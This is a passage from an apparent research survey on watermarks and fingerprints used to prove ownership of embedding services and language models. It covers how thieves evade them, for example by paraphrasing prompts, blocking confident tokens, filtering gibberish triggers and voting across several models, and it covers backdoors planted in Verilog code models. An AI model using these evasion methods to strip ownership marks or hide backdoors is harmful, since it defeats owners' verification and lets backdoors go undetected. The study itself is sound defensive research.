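| AG News | WARDEN | 96.9% | 20.2% | 89.0% → 89.0% |

The thief loses little accuracy even on AG News, where the attack discards a fifth of the unmarked texts. Under EmbMarker, the attack cut the share of marked texts in AG News from about 13% to 0.4%. Its main drawback is the number of queries, since ten extra versions of each of 5,000 texts take 50,000 more requests.

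The attack clearly defeats EmbMarker, but the evidence that it defeats WARDEN is weaker. Later papers treat a p-value below 0.05 as proof of copying, where the p-value is the chance that an innocent model would give a result at least as extreme. Fei and colleagues report the p-values after the attack only as orders of magnitude, 10⁻¹ for EmbMarker and 10⁻² for WARDEN, so a judge might still identify some copies marked with WARDEN. On SST-2, the low p-value is not evidence of copying, because the texts with trigger words were further from the secret vectors than the other texts after the attack.

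### Tying the mark to meaning

Fei and colleagues suggest making the mark depend on the text's meaning. RegionMarker does this by using regions of meaning, rather than words, as triggers. It uses a secret matrix to reduce each embedding to four numbers, then divides that space into 2⁴ = 16 regions. The owner marks about a fifth of these regions and gives each marked region its own secret vector.

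This scheme maps each text to a 4-bit code based on its meaning, compared with DAWN's 100-bit code. If a paraphrase has a 5% chance of flipping each bit independently, the whole 4-bit code stays the same 81% of the time. The drawback is that the service marks about a fifth of the regions, whereas DAWN marks 0.5% of queries. Customers can tolerate this because they receive a slightly shifted embedding instead of a wrong answer.

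In Yang and colleagues' tests on SST-2, paraphrasing reduced RegionMarker's cosine similarity signal from 0.119 to 0.074, which was still strong evidence of copying. An older scheme, WET, also survived paraphrasing because it transforms every embedding and needs no trigger. However, a thief could defeat WET, but not RegionMarker, by reordering the numbers in each embedding.

*From Essence to Defense* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SemMark, a scheme whose mark varies with meaning. SemMark marks half of the regions and uses a neural network to calculate the mark from the embedding, so similar texts get similar marks. The marked embeddings keep a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.97 with the true ones.

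Tying marks to meaning creates a new risk of false claims. When Li and colleagues replaced SemMark's calculated marks with one fixed vector, the test wrongly flagged a surrogate trained on unmarked embeddings, with p-values below 0.01 on all four datasets. Texts in different regions have different meanings, so some are naturally closer to any given vector. With the calculated marks, the test did not flag the unmarked surrogate.

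RegionMarker may have this problem, since it uses a fixed vector for each region and its main comparisons include no unmarked model. Its verification step also tests each marked region separately and uses the smallest p-value. With three independent tests and a threshold of 0.05, this would wrongly flag an unmarked model about 14% of the time.

The main experiments on RegionMarker and SemMark don't include the semantic perturbation attack. It should work less well against them, because adding an unrelated passage to a text would often move it into another region and change or remove its mark. The thief could instead look for borders between regions, where a slight rewording makes the embedding jump.

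*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) deals with watermarks in generated text, which identify the text rather than the model. It trains a mapping model to ignore edits that keep the meaning and respond to edits that change it. A model owner needs a mapping function that does the same.

Even meaning-based marks can be lost. In *Semantic Watermarking with Order-Robust Detection over Sub-sentence Units*, Diaa, Petit and Kerschbaum (2026) found that rewording, reordering and dividing sentences differently can all move the embeddings enough to hide the mark. An attacker with the detector and the secret key succeeded 65.5% of the time against k-SemStamp, an existing scheme. Against their own scheme, which uses units smaller than a sentence and depends less on the order of those units, the rate fell to 39.7%. The strongest attack they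 tried without that access succeeded against it 10.8% of the time.

### Rewriting prompts for a code generator

A thief who serves a stolen language model can also paraphrase each prompt before the model answers it. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Semantic Consensus Decoding* as a defence against hostile backdoors in models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. They fine-tuned three models on data with 5% poisoned examples. When a prompt contained the trigger, the models added a hidden register that did not affect the chip's normal function. An owner could plant a harmless watermark in the same way.

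GPT-5 then rewrote every prompt. The table gives the share of triggered prompts that still produced the hidden register, averaged over the three models. VerilogEval has 156 tasks and ResBench has 56.

| Trigger | VerilogEval, original | VerilogEval, paraphrased | ResBench, original | ResBench, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rare token "cf", three times | 90.2% | 12.4% | 95.2% | 2.4% |
| "Make sure the code is correct." | 89.1% | 10.0% | 89.9% | 1.8% |
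| "security" before "Verilog module" | 88.2% | 49.4% | 93.5% | 35.7% |
| Average | 89.2% | 23.9% | 92.9% | 13.3% |

Paraphrasing removes most of the meaningless tokens and added sentences, but it often turns "security" into "secure" or "safe", and the models respond to these words too. On ResBench, the paraphrased "security" trigger worked 14% of the time with CodeLlama but 61% with Qwen2.5-Coder. The instruction given to GPT-5, to turn an unsafe prompt into a "safe prompt", may have encouraged it to keep or add such words.

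A gentler rewrite preserves more triggers. Translating the prompts into Chinese and back left an average success rate of 69% on VerilogEval and 48% on ResBench. Paraphrasing also reduces utility by an amount that varies between tasks. On VerilogEval, the average share of designs that passed their functional tests fell only from 41.2% to 40.0%, but CodeLlama's share on ResBench fell from 51.2% to 43.5%.

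These success rates would still be too high for a thief to avoid detection. An unmarked model would almost never write in this register by chance, so even one hit is strong evidence that the model is marked. At a hit rate of 10%, 44 independent triggers give the judge a 99% chance of at least one hit.

Yang and colleagues propose a stronger defence that removes words instead of replacing them. A small network extracts the functional requirements from the prompt, such as "8-bit synchronous counter", and leaves out descriptions such as "security". At each step, the code model calculates scores for the next token from the full prompt and from the extracted requirements, and the server combines them:

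scores = S_short + e^(−βD) × (S_full − S_short).

Here D measures how much the two sets of scores differ, and β is 1.5. If the two sets nearly agree, the result is close to the scores for the full prompt. If a trigger makes them differ sharply, the scores for the short prompt dominate. This method lowered the average success rate to 2.2% on VerilogEval and 1.4% on ResBench, and one of the three models never produced the register. A thief who holds the model could use it, but would have to run the model on two prompts for every answer.

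The defence assumes that the trigger is in words that don't affect what the chip does. An owner could instead use an unusual combination of functional requirements as the trigger, such as a particular bit width with a particular type of reset. The thief could not remove that trigger without changing the design the prompt asks for. But a customer who needs that combination would also get the watermark response.

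## Do noise and voting defeat fingerprints in language models?

A classifier picks one of a fixed set of labels, so a server can count how often each label comes up. Two good answers from a language model to the same prompt rarely have the same wording, so the server has nothing obvious to count. The server can add noise to a prompt by deleting characters or having another model reword it, since it cannot add a small random number to a letter.

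Research on language models usually calls the mark a fingerprint, which here means a secret prompt and an expected reply. Three schemes appear in many of the experiments:

- Instructional Fingerprinting trains the model to respond to a jumble of characters from several scripts, plus a hint that the text is a fingerprint message, with a fixed "decrypted" word.
- HashChain, also called Chain & Hash, trains it to give arbitrary answers to ordinary-looking questions. One question asks for a favourite cloud shape, and the expected reply is "The answer is Iris".
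- ProFlingo does not change the model. The owner searches for a string of odd tokens that, in front of a simple question, makes the finished model answer wrongly, for example that the Sun rises in the north.

The strictest test requires the expected reply word for word, so one wrong token (a word or part of a word) makes the test fail. If each token in a 12-token reply has a 95% chance of being correct despite the noise, the whole reply is correct only 54% of the time.

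An unrelated language model will hardly ever answer "Iris" to a question about clouds, so a fingerprint check can require very few hits. In the comparison in *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026), one hit in eight queries is enough to verify Instructional Fingerprinting. If a thief cut the hit rate to 20%, that check would still identify the model 83% of the time.

SmoothLLM, a defence from 2023, combines character noise with voting to block prompts crafted to draw harmful answers from a model. The server changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, and an automatic check sorts the replies into harmful and harmless. The server then returns a reply from the larger group. The vote works because the check reduces each reply to a yes or no. A thief has no such check, because they don't know what the expected replies look like.

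### Deleting characters from the prompt

In *EverTracer*, Xu, Han and Xing (2025) deleted a random 5% or 10% of the characters in fingerprint prompts and repeated each setting ten times. They compared the three schemes above with their own, which doesn't use a fixed reply. In their scheme, the owner fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary texts, such as news articles. The judge later compares the probability that the suspect model assigns to each text with the probabilities it assigns to slightly reworded versions. A memorised text should have a higher probability than its reworded versions. A second model, trained on similar texts, corrects for phrases that would be likely under any model.

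The table gives hit rates. EverTracer's hit rate is the share of the 100 texts that the test recognises while wrongly flagging at most 5% of unseen texts. ProFlingo does not support LLaMA3.

| Fingerprint | LLaMA2, intact | 5% deleted | 10% deleted | LLaMA3, intact | 5% deleted | 10% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% | 95% | 75% | 100% | 87.5% | 92.5% |
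| HashChain | 90% | 82% | 68% | 100% | 36% | 28% |
| ProFlingo | 100% | 26% | 12% | – | – | – |
| EverTracer | 98% | 49% | 37% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

ProFlingo is the most fragile because its search tunes every token of the prompt, so even a small deletion can break the effect. Xu and colleagues think Instructional Fingerprinting survives because a dialogue template surrounds the trigger and spreads the information over more text.

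They suggest a reason for EverTracer's different results on the two models. Deletion may push a memorised text off its peak in a weaker model such as LLaMA2, whereas LLaMA3 may be good enough at language to connect the damaged text with the original. HashChain doesn't fit this explanation because it did much worse on LLaMA3, which they had not expected. With only ten HashChain questions per model, a quirk of the training could account for some of the gap.

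At 10% deletion on LLaMA2, EverTracer's AUC was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. EverTracer also needs the suspect's API to return token probabilities, which a thief can withhold.

Xu and colleagues do not report how well the models answered ordinary prompts after the same deletions, so the loss of utility is unknown. It could be large, because deleting 5% of characters damages about 23% of five-letter words, and deleting 10% damages 41%. Deleting 10% also removes a digit from about a third of four-digit numbers, which can change the right answer to a calculation.

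Deleting characters alone does little to protect the thief, except against ProFlingo. If each of ten HashChain questions has an independent 28% chance of working, at least one will work 96% of the time. The judge can also repeat the questions for more chances if the server deletes different characters each time.

Counting identical replies to several damaged copies of a question might even help the owner. Suppose each copy of a HashChain question has a 28% chance of drawing "The answer is Iris" and no two ordinary replies have the same wording. Two identical replies then win the vote, so voting over ten copies returns the expected reply 82% of the time. To avoid this, the thief would have to compare replies by meaning or intervene while the model is writing.

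### Suppressing the reply

Nasery, Contente and colleagues (2025), in *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?*, studied a thief who holds the model and interferes with its replies or refuses suspicious prompts. They identify four weaknesses:

- Many judges look for a fixed text. The thief can block the words that the model is most likely to start with and let it continue with others.
- A model is usually far more confident about a memorised reply than about ordinary text. The thief can block words only where the confidence looks suspicious, which spares most ordinary answers.
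- Prompts that come from an automatic search often look like gibberish, so a small language model can pick them out.
- Some schemes leave a statistical pattern in the wording of many replies. The thief can learn part of this pattern from the model's other output and counteract it.

The attacks were tested against ten fingerprinting schemes on Llama and Qwen models with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The table gives quality loss as the relative fall in average score across four benchmarks covering instruction following, mathematics, science and trivia.

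| Fingerprint | Main weakness | Fingerprints suppressed | Quality lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | Fixed reply, high confidence | 100% | under 5% |
| Perinucleus | Fixed reply, high confidence | 100% | under 5% |
| ImF (Implicit Fingerprint) | Fixed reply, high confidence | 100% | about 5% |
| HashChain | Fixed reply, high confidence | 95% | under 6% |
| FPEdit | Fixed reply | about 90% | about 10% |
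| EditMF | Fixed reply | about 70% to 95% | very little |
| ProFlingo, RoFL, MergePrint | Unnatural prompts | 100% | almost none |
| Domain-specific watermark | Statistical pattern | 65% | about 8% |

(Their overview lists 100% for HashChain and FPEdit as well, but the detailed experiments gave these lower figures.)

The attacks clearly defeat the schemes at 100%, but some of the others would still give the judge enough evidence. About six of HashChain's 128 fingerprints still worked in this test. EditMF teaches the model invented facts, such as the name of the main character in a novel that doesn't exist. On the Llama model, about five of the 16 facts survived when the judge could ask each question in four ways, and an unrelated model would have no way of knowing any of them.

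The domain-specific watermark makes certain words slightly more common in replies on a chosen subject, such as health. After the attack, 35% of replies still showed the pattern with a p-value below 0.01. In 100 independent replies, that would be 35, compared with one expected by chance. Nasery and colleagues acknowledge that a judge could combine queries in this way, and consider this scheme more secure than schemes based on memorised replies.

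Detection also depends on how the judge compares texts. Under Instructional Fingerprinting, changing only the first token of the reply defeated a judge who required the expected text at the start. A judge who searched for the hidden word anywhere in the reply still found it for about half of the fingerprints on one model and 30% on another. The thief had to block more words to suppress those too, but this still reduced quality by less than 5%. The judge in these tests read only the first 24 tokens, and some models produced the expected word late in the reply, so a longer reply might reveal more fingerprints.

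An owner could train the fingerprint less strongly so that the model's confidence doesn't reveal it. But Nasery and colleagues point out that further training by the thief removes weak fingerprints more easily. Owners of image models have a similar problem, since a trigger that survives noise can stand out for its stability.

The closest equivalent to adding noise to the output is raising the temperature, which makes the model choose less likely words more often. This seems to be a poor attack. Sun and colleagues compared six fingerprinting methods on three models, and every method still identified all three at a temperature of 1.0. Nasery and colleagues rejected stronger randomness because earlier work had found that it greatly reduces quality.

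### Requiring several models to agree

In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) combined three models in two ways. In the first, each model lists its most probable next tokens, and the server generally keeps only tokens that appear on at least two lists. It then averages each token's probability across the models and picks the token with the highest average. In the second, each model writes a whole answer, then votes for whichever of the other two answers is less surprising given its own token probabilities. The server returns the answer with the most votes.

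Suppose the stolen model gives "Iris" a 99% probability after a HashChain question, while the other two models have never seen this fingerprint. Simple averaging gives "Iris" 33%, which can still be the highest probability if the other models spread theirs over many words. Under the agreement rule, the server drops "Iris" because it is on only one model's list. When image classifiers voted together, some triggers still worked because other models happened to guess the right label. Such guesses are much rarer here because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens.

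The results support this explanation. An existing method that averages three models without requiring agreement suppressed from 0% to 100% of fingerprints, depending on the scheme and the stolen model. The table shows average results for the two agreement methods across six stolen models with ten fingerprints each.

| Fingerprint | Agreement on tokens | Choice among whole answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100% suppressed | 98% |
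| HashChain | 100% | 100% |
| ImF | 100% | 78% |

ImF pairs an ordinary writing task with a sentence that fits it, so the other models don't assign the expected reply a very low probability. On LLaMA2, the whole-answer method suppressed only half of these fingerprints, so the judge would still get five hits out of ten.

All three models in each group carried a fingerprint. When all three owners ran their tests, agreement on tokens still suppressed at least 90% of each owner's fingerprints. Choosing whole answers worked less well when all three models used the same fingerprinting scheme with different secrets.

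Fu and colleagues counted a fingerprint as suppressed if the reply differed at all from the expected text. This standard favors the thief in tests of ImF, whose replies are full sentences. In one expected reply, an official "declined further questions", and changing a single word of that reply would count as suppression. A judge who measured similarity might still see a resemblance, but would have to rule out the possibility that any model given the same task would write a similar sentence.

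Across six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, agreement on tokens was on average at least as accurate as the best single model in each group. The whole-answer method was usually more accurate than the stolen model, but slightly less accurate in one case. Some of these gains may come from repairing damage the fingerprints did. LLaMA3.1 averaged 25% after Fu and colleagues trained ImF into it, compared with 58% with either of the other two fingerprints.

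The thief has to run three models for every query. Fu and colleagues give no figures for time or memory, but three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters together need about 45 gigabytes for their weights at the usual precision, compared with about 15 for one model. The token method has to wait for the slowest model at every step, and the whole-answer method needs extra runs to score the answers.

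Nasery and colleagues assume that the thief has no other model as good as the stolen one, since otherwise there would be little reason to steal it. Fu and colleagues, however, chose the best performers available as their two auxiliary models. If only the stolen model gives the correct answer, the agreement rule may delete that answer just as it deletes a fingerprint. General benchmarks are a weak test of this loss because the three models have learned many of the same things. A better test would use a stolen model with specialist knowledge that the auxiliaries lack.

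### Natural prompts and triggers spread over a conversation

Owners can avoid input filters by writing fingerprint prompts that look ordinary. A common measure of how ordinary a text looks is perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts the text well. Under GPT-2, a small model, two sets of ordinary instructions average 124 and 173. HashChain's questions score 168, Instructional Fingerprinting's jumbled strings score 245, and ProFlingo's prompts score over 5,000.

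*CTCC* (cross-turn contextual correlation, 2025) goes further by spreading the trigger over several turns of a conversation. In the paper's example, a user first says that they don't like drinking water and later says that they drank three bottles today. Neither message is unusual on its own, but the contradiction triggers the expected reply. The owner also trains the model not to give that reply to consistent versions of the same conversations. The trigger prompts have a perplexity of 74, lower than that of ordinary instructions.

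With 5% of characters deleted, CTCC's hit rate fell from 100% to 91% on LLaMA2 and 89% on Mistral, another open model. With 10% deleted, it fell to 80% on LLaMA2 and 81% on Mistral. *CTCC* attributes this robustness to spreading the trigger over more text. But Instructional Fingerprinting did better in three of the four comparisons, so CTCC's advantage over that scheme is its natural appearance rather than its resistance to deletion.

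The evidence that CTCC rarely triggers on ordinary conversations is weaker than it looks. The fingerprint never triggered on 5,000 samples from Dolly, an instruction dataset, but those samples are single requests and cannot contain a contradiction between turns. A more relevant test on 200 natural conversations also found no false triggers, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5%.

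The paper also argues that an accidental contradiction would rarely fall on the right pair of turns. If all pairs are equally likely, the chance at turn i is

p = 2 / (i × (i − 1)),

which is still one in six at the fourth turn.

A fingerprint that relies on a fixed reply can be suppressed even if its trigger looks natural. Fu and colleagues used both of their methods on six models with CTCC fingerprints and suppressed every fingerprint, because the other models had not learned to respond to the contradiction that served as the trigger. *Construction-Driven Injection* (2026), a later scheme that mixes languages within a prompt, also uses prompts designed to have the statistics of natural text. But it checks whether the output begins with the expected reply, the kind of test Nasery and colleagues found easiest to evade.

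### Evidence from many replies

Owners can also combine weak evidence from many prompts instead of relying on a few exact replies. LLMPrint, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, introduced, works on models that are already public:

1. The owner picks about 300 pairs of words.
2. For each pair, an automatic search finds a prompt that makes the owner's model slightly prefer one of the two words as the start of its reply.
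3. The judge sends each prompt to the suspect 100 times and records which of the two words comes up more often.
4. The judge counts how many of the 300 preferences match and compares the result with the scores of unrelated models.

Here the judge takes the majority vote, so random variation in the replies matters less. If unrelated models matched each of 300 preferences half the time, independently, they would average 150 matches with a standard deviation of 8.7. A copy that matches 90% would still match 222 after the thief's noise reversed a fifth of its preferences, more than eight standard deviations above that average. In practice, unrelated models may share preferences, so LLMPrint sets its pass mark from measured scores.

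Hu and colleagues tested LLMPrint on almost 700 retrained or compressed versions of five models. Using only text output, it recognised 81% to 98% of the copies, depending on the model and the type of change, and wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of unrelated models. A perplexity filter blocked about a fifth of the prompts for Llama 3, but LLMPrint still identified 92% of the retrained copies with the rest. The full test takes 30,000 queries, which the operator of a suspected copy could notice or limit.

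A thief who knew the prompts and word pairs could retrain the model to escape detection completely. When the thief knew only the general method, almost none of the copies escaped. These attacks altered the model and left the judge's prompts intact. Deleting parts of the prompts or paraphrasing them could be more dangerous, because LLMPrint's prompts come from the same kind of search as ProFlingo's and are designed to sit close to a decision boundary. If a small deletion makes most of the preferences random, sending more prompts will help only a little.

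*Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) reduces the problem of varied wording by scoring constrained answers. It looks for altered prompts that make the owner's model give an answer it would be unlikely to give to the original prompt. Limiting the answers to a short list makes scoring easier, but it also lets the thief use voting again.

PROSE, a method from Sun and colleagues, uses no special prompts. It trains the model to express its conclusions in certain grammatical patterns whenever it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis. The patterns describe how the parts of a sentence relate in meaning, so different words can carry the same mark. The judge asks 100 natural questions and counts the patterns.

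Unmarked models produce a match in at most about 3% of replies. Sun and colleagues used a cautious inequality to set the threshold at 22 matches, limiting the risk of a false claim to one in a thousand. An exact binomial calculation, assuming independent replies, lowers the threshold to ten for the same risk, so a thief would have to suppress more than 90% of the patterns to be safe.

PROSE identified the marked model in all 57 combinations of model and condition, including altered prompts and altered replies, with no false claims against the unmarked models tested. Even a surrogate that took only 5% of its training data from the chosen subject passed the threshold. The most likely weakness is that the mark appears in ordinary answers, so a thief can collect thousands of them and look for sentence patterns that are unusual compared with those of other models. Sun and colleagues assume that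 the thief knows the general design but not the secret patterns, but a determined thief might recover some of them.

*From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes TOPF, a November 2026 method that leaves the model unchanged and uses ordinary prompts. The owner collects the suspect model's replies and calculates the probability that the owner's model and each of three unrelated models would assign to each token. A small neural network then predicts which of the four the suspect most resembles. TOPF needs only text from the suspect, and the replies can vary from one query to the next.

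The test set included retrained, merged and compressed copies, as well as copies that received paraphrased prompts. At a 3% rate of false claims, TOPF recognised 89% to 93% of the copies of three reasoning models. For ordinary language models, it recognised 100% of the copies of Qwen2.5 and 87% of those of Mistral, but only 54% of those of Llama 3.1. A 3% rate of false claims is much too high for a match to count as proof on its own, although it may be low enough for deciding which models to investigate.

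Neither PROSE nor TOPF lists a group of models answering together among the changes it was designed to withstand. Fu and colleagues' token method would be a demanding test for both, because three models would jointly write every sentence the judge receives.

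## Does theory say that either the watermark or the evasion must win?

Most of the relevant theory concerns hostile backdoors, which an attacker plants and a defender tries to neutralise. In an ownership dispute, the honest owner plants the backdoor and the thief tries to neutralise it. A theorem that helps the defender therefore helps the thief, and a proof that nobody can find a backdoor helps the owner.

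However, some defences are of little use to a thief because they require correctly labelled data and a lot of computation. A thief with enough of both could train a model instead of stealing one.

### Three possibilities instead of two

Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, proved that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a watermark, an adversarial defence or a transferable attack. They define each as a game between a verifier, who sends queries, and a prover, who answers them. They measure computing power by circuit size, which is the number of elementary logic operations in a circuit. Below, ε is the error rate that counts as low, such as 1%.

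In the watermark game, the verifier is the owner, who trains a model and prepares a list of queries. The prover receives both. The watermark has to meet four conditions:

- The model's error rate is at most ε.
- Someone with the owner's computing budget can train a model from scratch that answers the queries with an error rate of at most 2ε.
- Every prover with the thief's smaller budget has an error rate above 2ε on the queries, despite holding the model.
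- Such a prover cannot reliably tell the queries from ordinary inputs.

The owner therefore recognises a copy by its wrong answers, whatever those answers are. The owner would still catch a thief who returned random labels for suspicious queries, although random labels defeat a judge who looks for particular planted answers.

In the adversarial defence game, the prover trains a model and shows it to the verifier, who then sends queries. The prover must either keep the error rate on these queries to at most 7ε or announce that a test is under way. It must not announce a test when the inputs are ordinary.

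In a transferable attack, the verifier sends queries without supplying a model. Every prover within the budget gets more than a 2ε fraction of them wrong and cannot tell them from ordinary inputs, even though the budget is large enough to learn the task. These queries cannot prove ownership because models that were not stolen fail on them too. The crafted pictures that Liu and colleagues used for false claims are similar in practice, although nobody has proved that they fool every model.

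### Why at least one must exist

The proof combines the three definitions in a single game. The owner chooses a procedure that produces a model and a list of queries. The suspect chooses a procedure that receives the model and a list of inputs, and returns answers and possibly an alarm. A coin toss decides whether that list contains the owner's queries or ordinary inputs. The suspect wins on the owner's queries by answering well or raising the alarm, and on ordinary inputs by answering well without raising it. The suspect also wins if the owner's model is inaccurate.

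Such a game has an equilibrium, in which each side picks its procedure at random from a suitable mixture and neither can gain by changing the mixture. The suspect's chance of winning at this equilibrium decides which of the three things exists:

1. If it is at least 19/24, or about 79%, the suspect's mixture copes with every owner and can serve as a defence. The defender trains a model, runs the mixture on incoming queries, and raises the alarm if the mixture does so or if its answers differ from the model's on more than 3ε of the queries.
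2. If it is lower, the owner's queries are too hard for every suspect with the smaller budget. If a model trained from scratch can still answer them, they form a watermark.
3. If a model trained from scratch cannot answer them either, the queries form a transferable attack.

The two sides need different budgets because a mixture takes more computation than a single procedure. If each procedure has size s, about s log s of them are enough to approximate the equilibrium, and a circuit that contains them all has size roughly s², ignoring logarithms. The theorem therefore gives the owner a budget S and limits the thief to less than about √S / log S. If S is a trillion, the thief's limit is about 25,000, ignoring constants. This limit is also below the budget that the theorem sets aside for training a model from scratch, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the watermark resists a thief with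 enough computation to do that.

Głuch and colleagues offer a rule of thumb based on this gap, that a defender who uses about T² compute will succeed against an attacker limited to T if a defence exists. They treat a defender's failure at T² as evidence of a transferable attack. But under their theorem, the task could have a watermark instead.

The formal guarantees are much weaker than the definitions suggest. A thief may pass the watermark test up to 19 times in 24, while an honest developer who follows a suitable training procedure passes at least 21 times in 24. A thief could therefore be only 5/3 times as likely to fail the test as an honest developer, which makes failure very weak evidence of theft. The owner's model has to be accurate only 10 times in 24. The theorem also guarantees only that one of the three things exists for at least a third of input sizes.

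### A task where everyone fails the same queries

To show that transferable attacks exist, Głuch and colleagues built a task that uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process encrypted data without decrypting it. The inputs are points on a circle, and a hidden line through the centre separates the positive points from the negative ones. Half of the inputs are encrypted, and their answers must be encrypted too. A prover can learn the line from the unencrypted examples and then apply it to the encrypted ones.

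The attacker also learns the line approximately, picks points close to it, and encrypts them. Nobody without the secret key can tell these encryptions apart from encryptions of random points.

Suppose ε is 0.1%. An attacker with a budget of around 1/ε can locate the line well enough to pick points from a narrow strip around it that covers about ε of the circle. A prover with a budget of around 1/ε² still misclassifies about 10ε² of all points, and these errors lie inside the strip. The prover therefore gets about 10ε²/ε, or 1%, of the encrypted queries wrong. Half of the queries are encrypted, so the overall error rate is about 0.5%, above the limit of 2ε, or 0.2%.

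The attack needs both unencrypted and encrypted inputs. The attacker uses the unencrypted examples to learn which points lie near the line, and encryption keeps the prover from noticing that too many points lie near it.

The three-way theorem does not quite cover this example, because it applies only to tasks with one correct label and an encrypted answer can take many valid forms. Głuch and colleagues also proved that any task with a transferable attack yields two kinds of data that differ greatly but that no prover within the budget can tell apart. Cryptographers use such pairs as building blocks, so simple tasks should not have transferable attacks.

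### Simple tasks and VC dimension

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension measures how flexible a class of models is. It is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Lines through the centre of a circle have a VC dimension of 2, while a neural network's typically grows at least in proportion to its number of weights.

For classes with VC dimension d, Głuch and colleagues proved that a defence exists against every attacker, even one with unlimited computing power. The defender trains a model on N labelled examples and later uses them to decide which queries in a batch are too unusual to answer safely. If there are too many of these, the defender raises the alarm. The proof sets

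N = d × log²(d) / ε³,

and the batch has to contain N queries too. With d at 1,000 and ε at 1%, N is between 50 and 100 billion, depending on the base of the logarithm. A judge with a hundred triggers would never send that many. The defender also trains the model, so the theorem does not tell a thief how to clean up a stolen one.

Głuch and colleagues also describe a simple task that is supposed to have both a watermark and a defence. Among 100d² numbered items, exactly d have the label 1. The owner finds a few of those d items, trains the model to label them 0, and keeps them as triggers. A thief with a small budget cannot tell that these labels are wrong.

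The proof that an honest developer would pass this test seems mistaken, because it treats the triggers as random items when every trigger has the true label 1. With a million positive items and ten triggers, the owner needs about two billion samples to find enough positives. An honest developer with the same number of samples has seen only 0.002% of the items and will almost certainly label all ten triggers 0, just as a copy would. The example therefore does not show that both can exist for one task, although the three-way theorem allows it.

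### What the theorem leaves open about noise

Adding noise and taking a vote is only one of the suspect's possible strategies. Adi's scheme may fail at a particular noise level even if the task has a watermark in this sense, and if the task has a defence, it may not involve noise. The proof does not identify a practical scheme for either side, because it relies on an equilibrium over an exponentially large set of circuits. Głuch and colleagues suggest replacing the circuits with neural networks and searching for good strategies by repeated play.

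Many real watermarks do not meet the definition. Adi's triggers are abstract pictures, which are easy to tell from ordinary photographs, so they fail the fourth condition. DAWN's triggers come closer because they are ordinary queries, but DAWN still doesn't meet the definition because the model's owner doesn't train the copy.

Pal and Vidal (2020), whom Głuch and colleagues cite, address noise more directly. They show that randomized smoothing and a standard method of altering inputs can form an equilibrium under a restricted model of additive noise. Their result concerns attacks on an honestly trained model, not planted triggers.

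### Correcting an answer without finding the trigger

Smoothing fails if the owner has planted the watermark response throughout the neighbourhood of a trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues therefore query the model at random points far from the suspicious input and work out the answer from the model's outputs at those points.

They adapted the idea from research in the 1980s on correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for addition modulo n gives wrong answers to a random 15% of requests. To add x and y, a user can pick a random number u, ask for x + u and y − u, and then ask the program to add the results. All three answers are correct about 61% of the time, so a majority vote over many values of u almost always gives the right sum. The user never sends the original request and doesn't need to know whether the program would have answered it correctly.

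The same approach works for a model whose correct answers follow a linear rule, f(x) = a·x. For any u,

f(x + u) − f(u) = a·x + a·u − a·u = a·x.

Let a = (2, −1) and x = (3, 4), so the correct answer, a·x, is 2, and suppose the owner has planted the answer 50 at x. With u = (1, −2), the server queries the model at x + u = (4, 2) and gets 6, then queries it at u and gets 4. The difference is 2, the correct answer.

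However, only u is certain to be an ordinary input. The point x + u depends on x, which the owner chose, and may lie in a region that the owner has corrupted or outside the range where the model works. Suppose each feature runs from 0 to 1 and x is 0.5 in every feature. If u is uniformly random, x + u stays within range about half the time with one feature, but only about once in 1,024 attempts with ten features. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues reject the similar formula f(u) + f(x − u) for this reason.

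Their method chooses two points that each look ordinary:

1. Pick a uniformly random point z₁ from the allowed range.
2. Draw a line from x through z₁ to the edge of the range.
3. Pick a second point z₂ on this line so that z₂, considered alone, is also uniformly random over the range.
4. Query the model at both points and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x.
5. Repeat with new points and take the median result.

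If the points lie at distances r₁ and r₂ from x, the estimate in step 4 is

f(x) ≈ (r₂ f(z₁) − r₁ f(z₂)) / (r₂ − r₁).

When the server chooses z₂ along the line, it has to pick distances near the edge of the range much more often than distances near x. If the range is a ball in ten dimensions centred on x, only 1/1,024 of its volume lies within half the radius, but a uniform choice along the line would put half of the points there. The owner could then corrupt a small central region and affect many of the estimates.

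If the model is wrong on 1% of ordinary inputs, at least 98% of the pairs contain no wrong answer, whatever the owner planted around x. Taking the median removes the influence of the remaining pairs.

Small inaccuracies are a bigger problem, because both points usually lie close together near the edge, so extending the line to x magnifies any error. With n features, the theorem guarantees a corrected answer within δ only if the model is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture and δ = 0.1, that is about 1.6 millionths. When the correct answers follow a polynomial of degree k, the server queries k + 1 points on the line, and the error can grow by a factor of order (nk²)^k. For a quadratic rule with 3,072 inputs, that is about 150 million, ignoring constant factors.

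### What the true labels have to satisfy

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues aim for a corrected answer that is essentially the same whichever accurate model the server starts from. This would be ideal for a thief, because nothing the owner planted could affect the answer by more than the permitted error.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the owner being honest. It requires the model to be accurate on most ordinary inputs, which a thief can check with a small labelled sample. The stronger assumptions are about the task. In the linear and polynomial cases, ordinary inputs must be uniformly distributed over a known convex range (one that includes every point between any two of its points), and the true answers must be close to a linear or polynomial rule.

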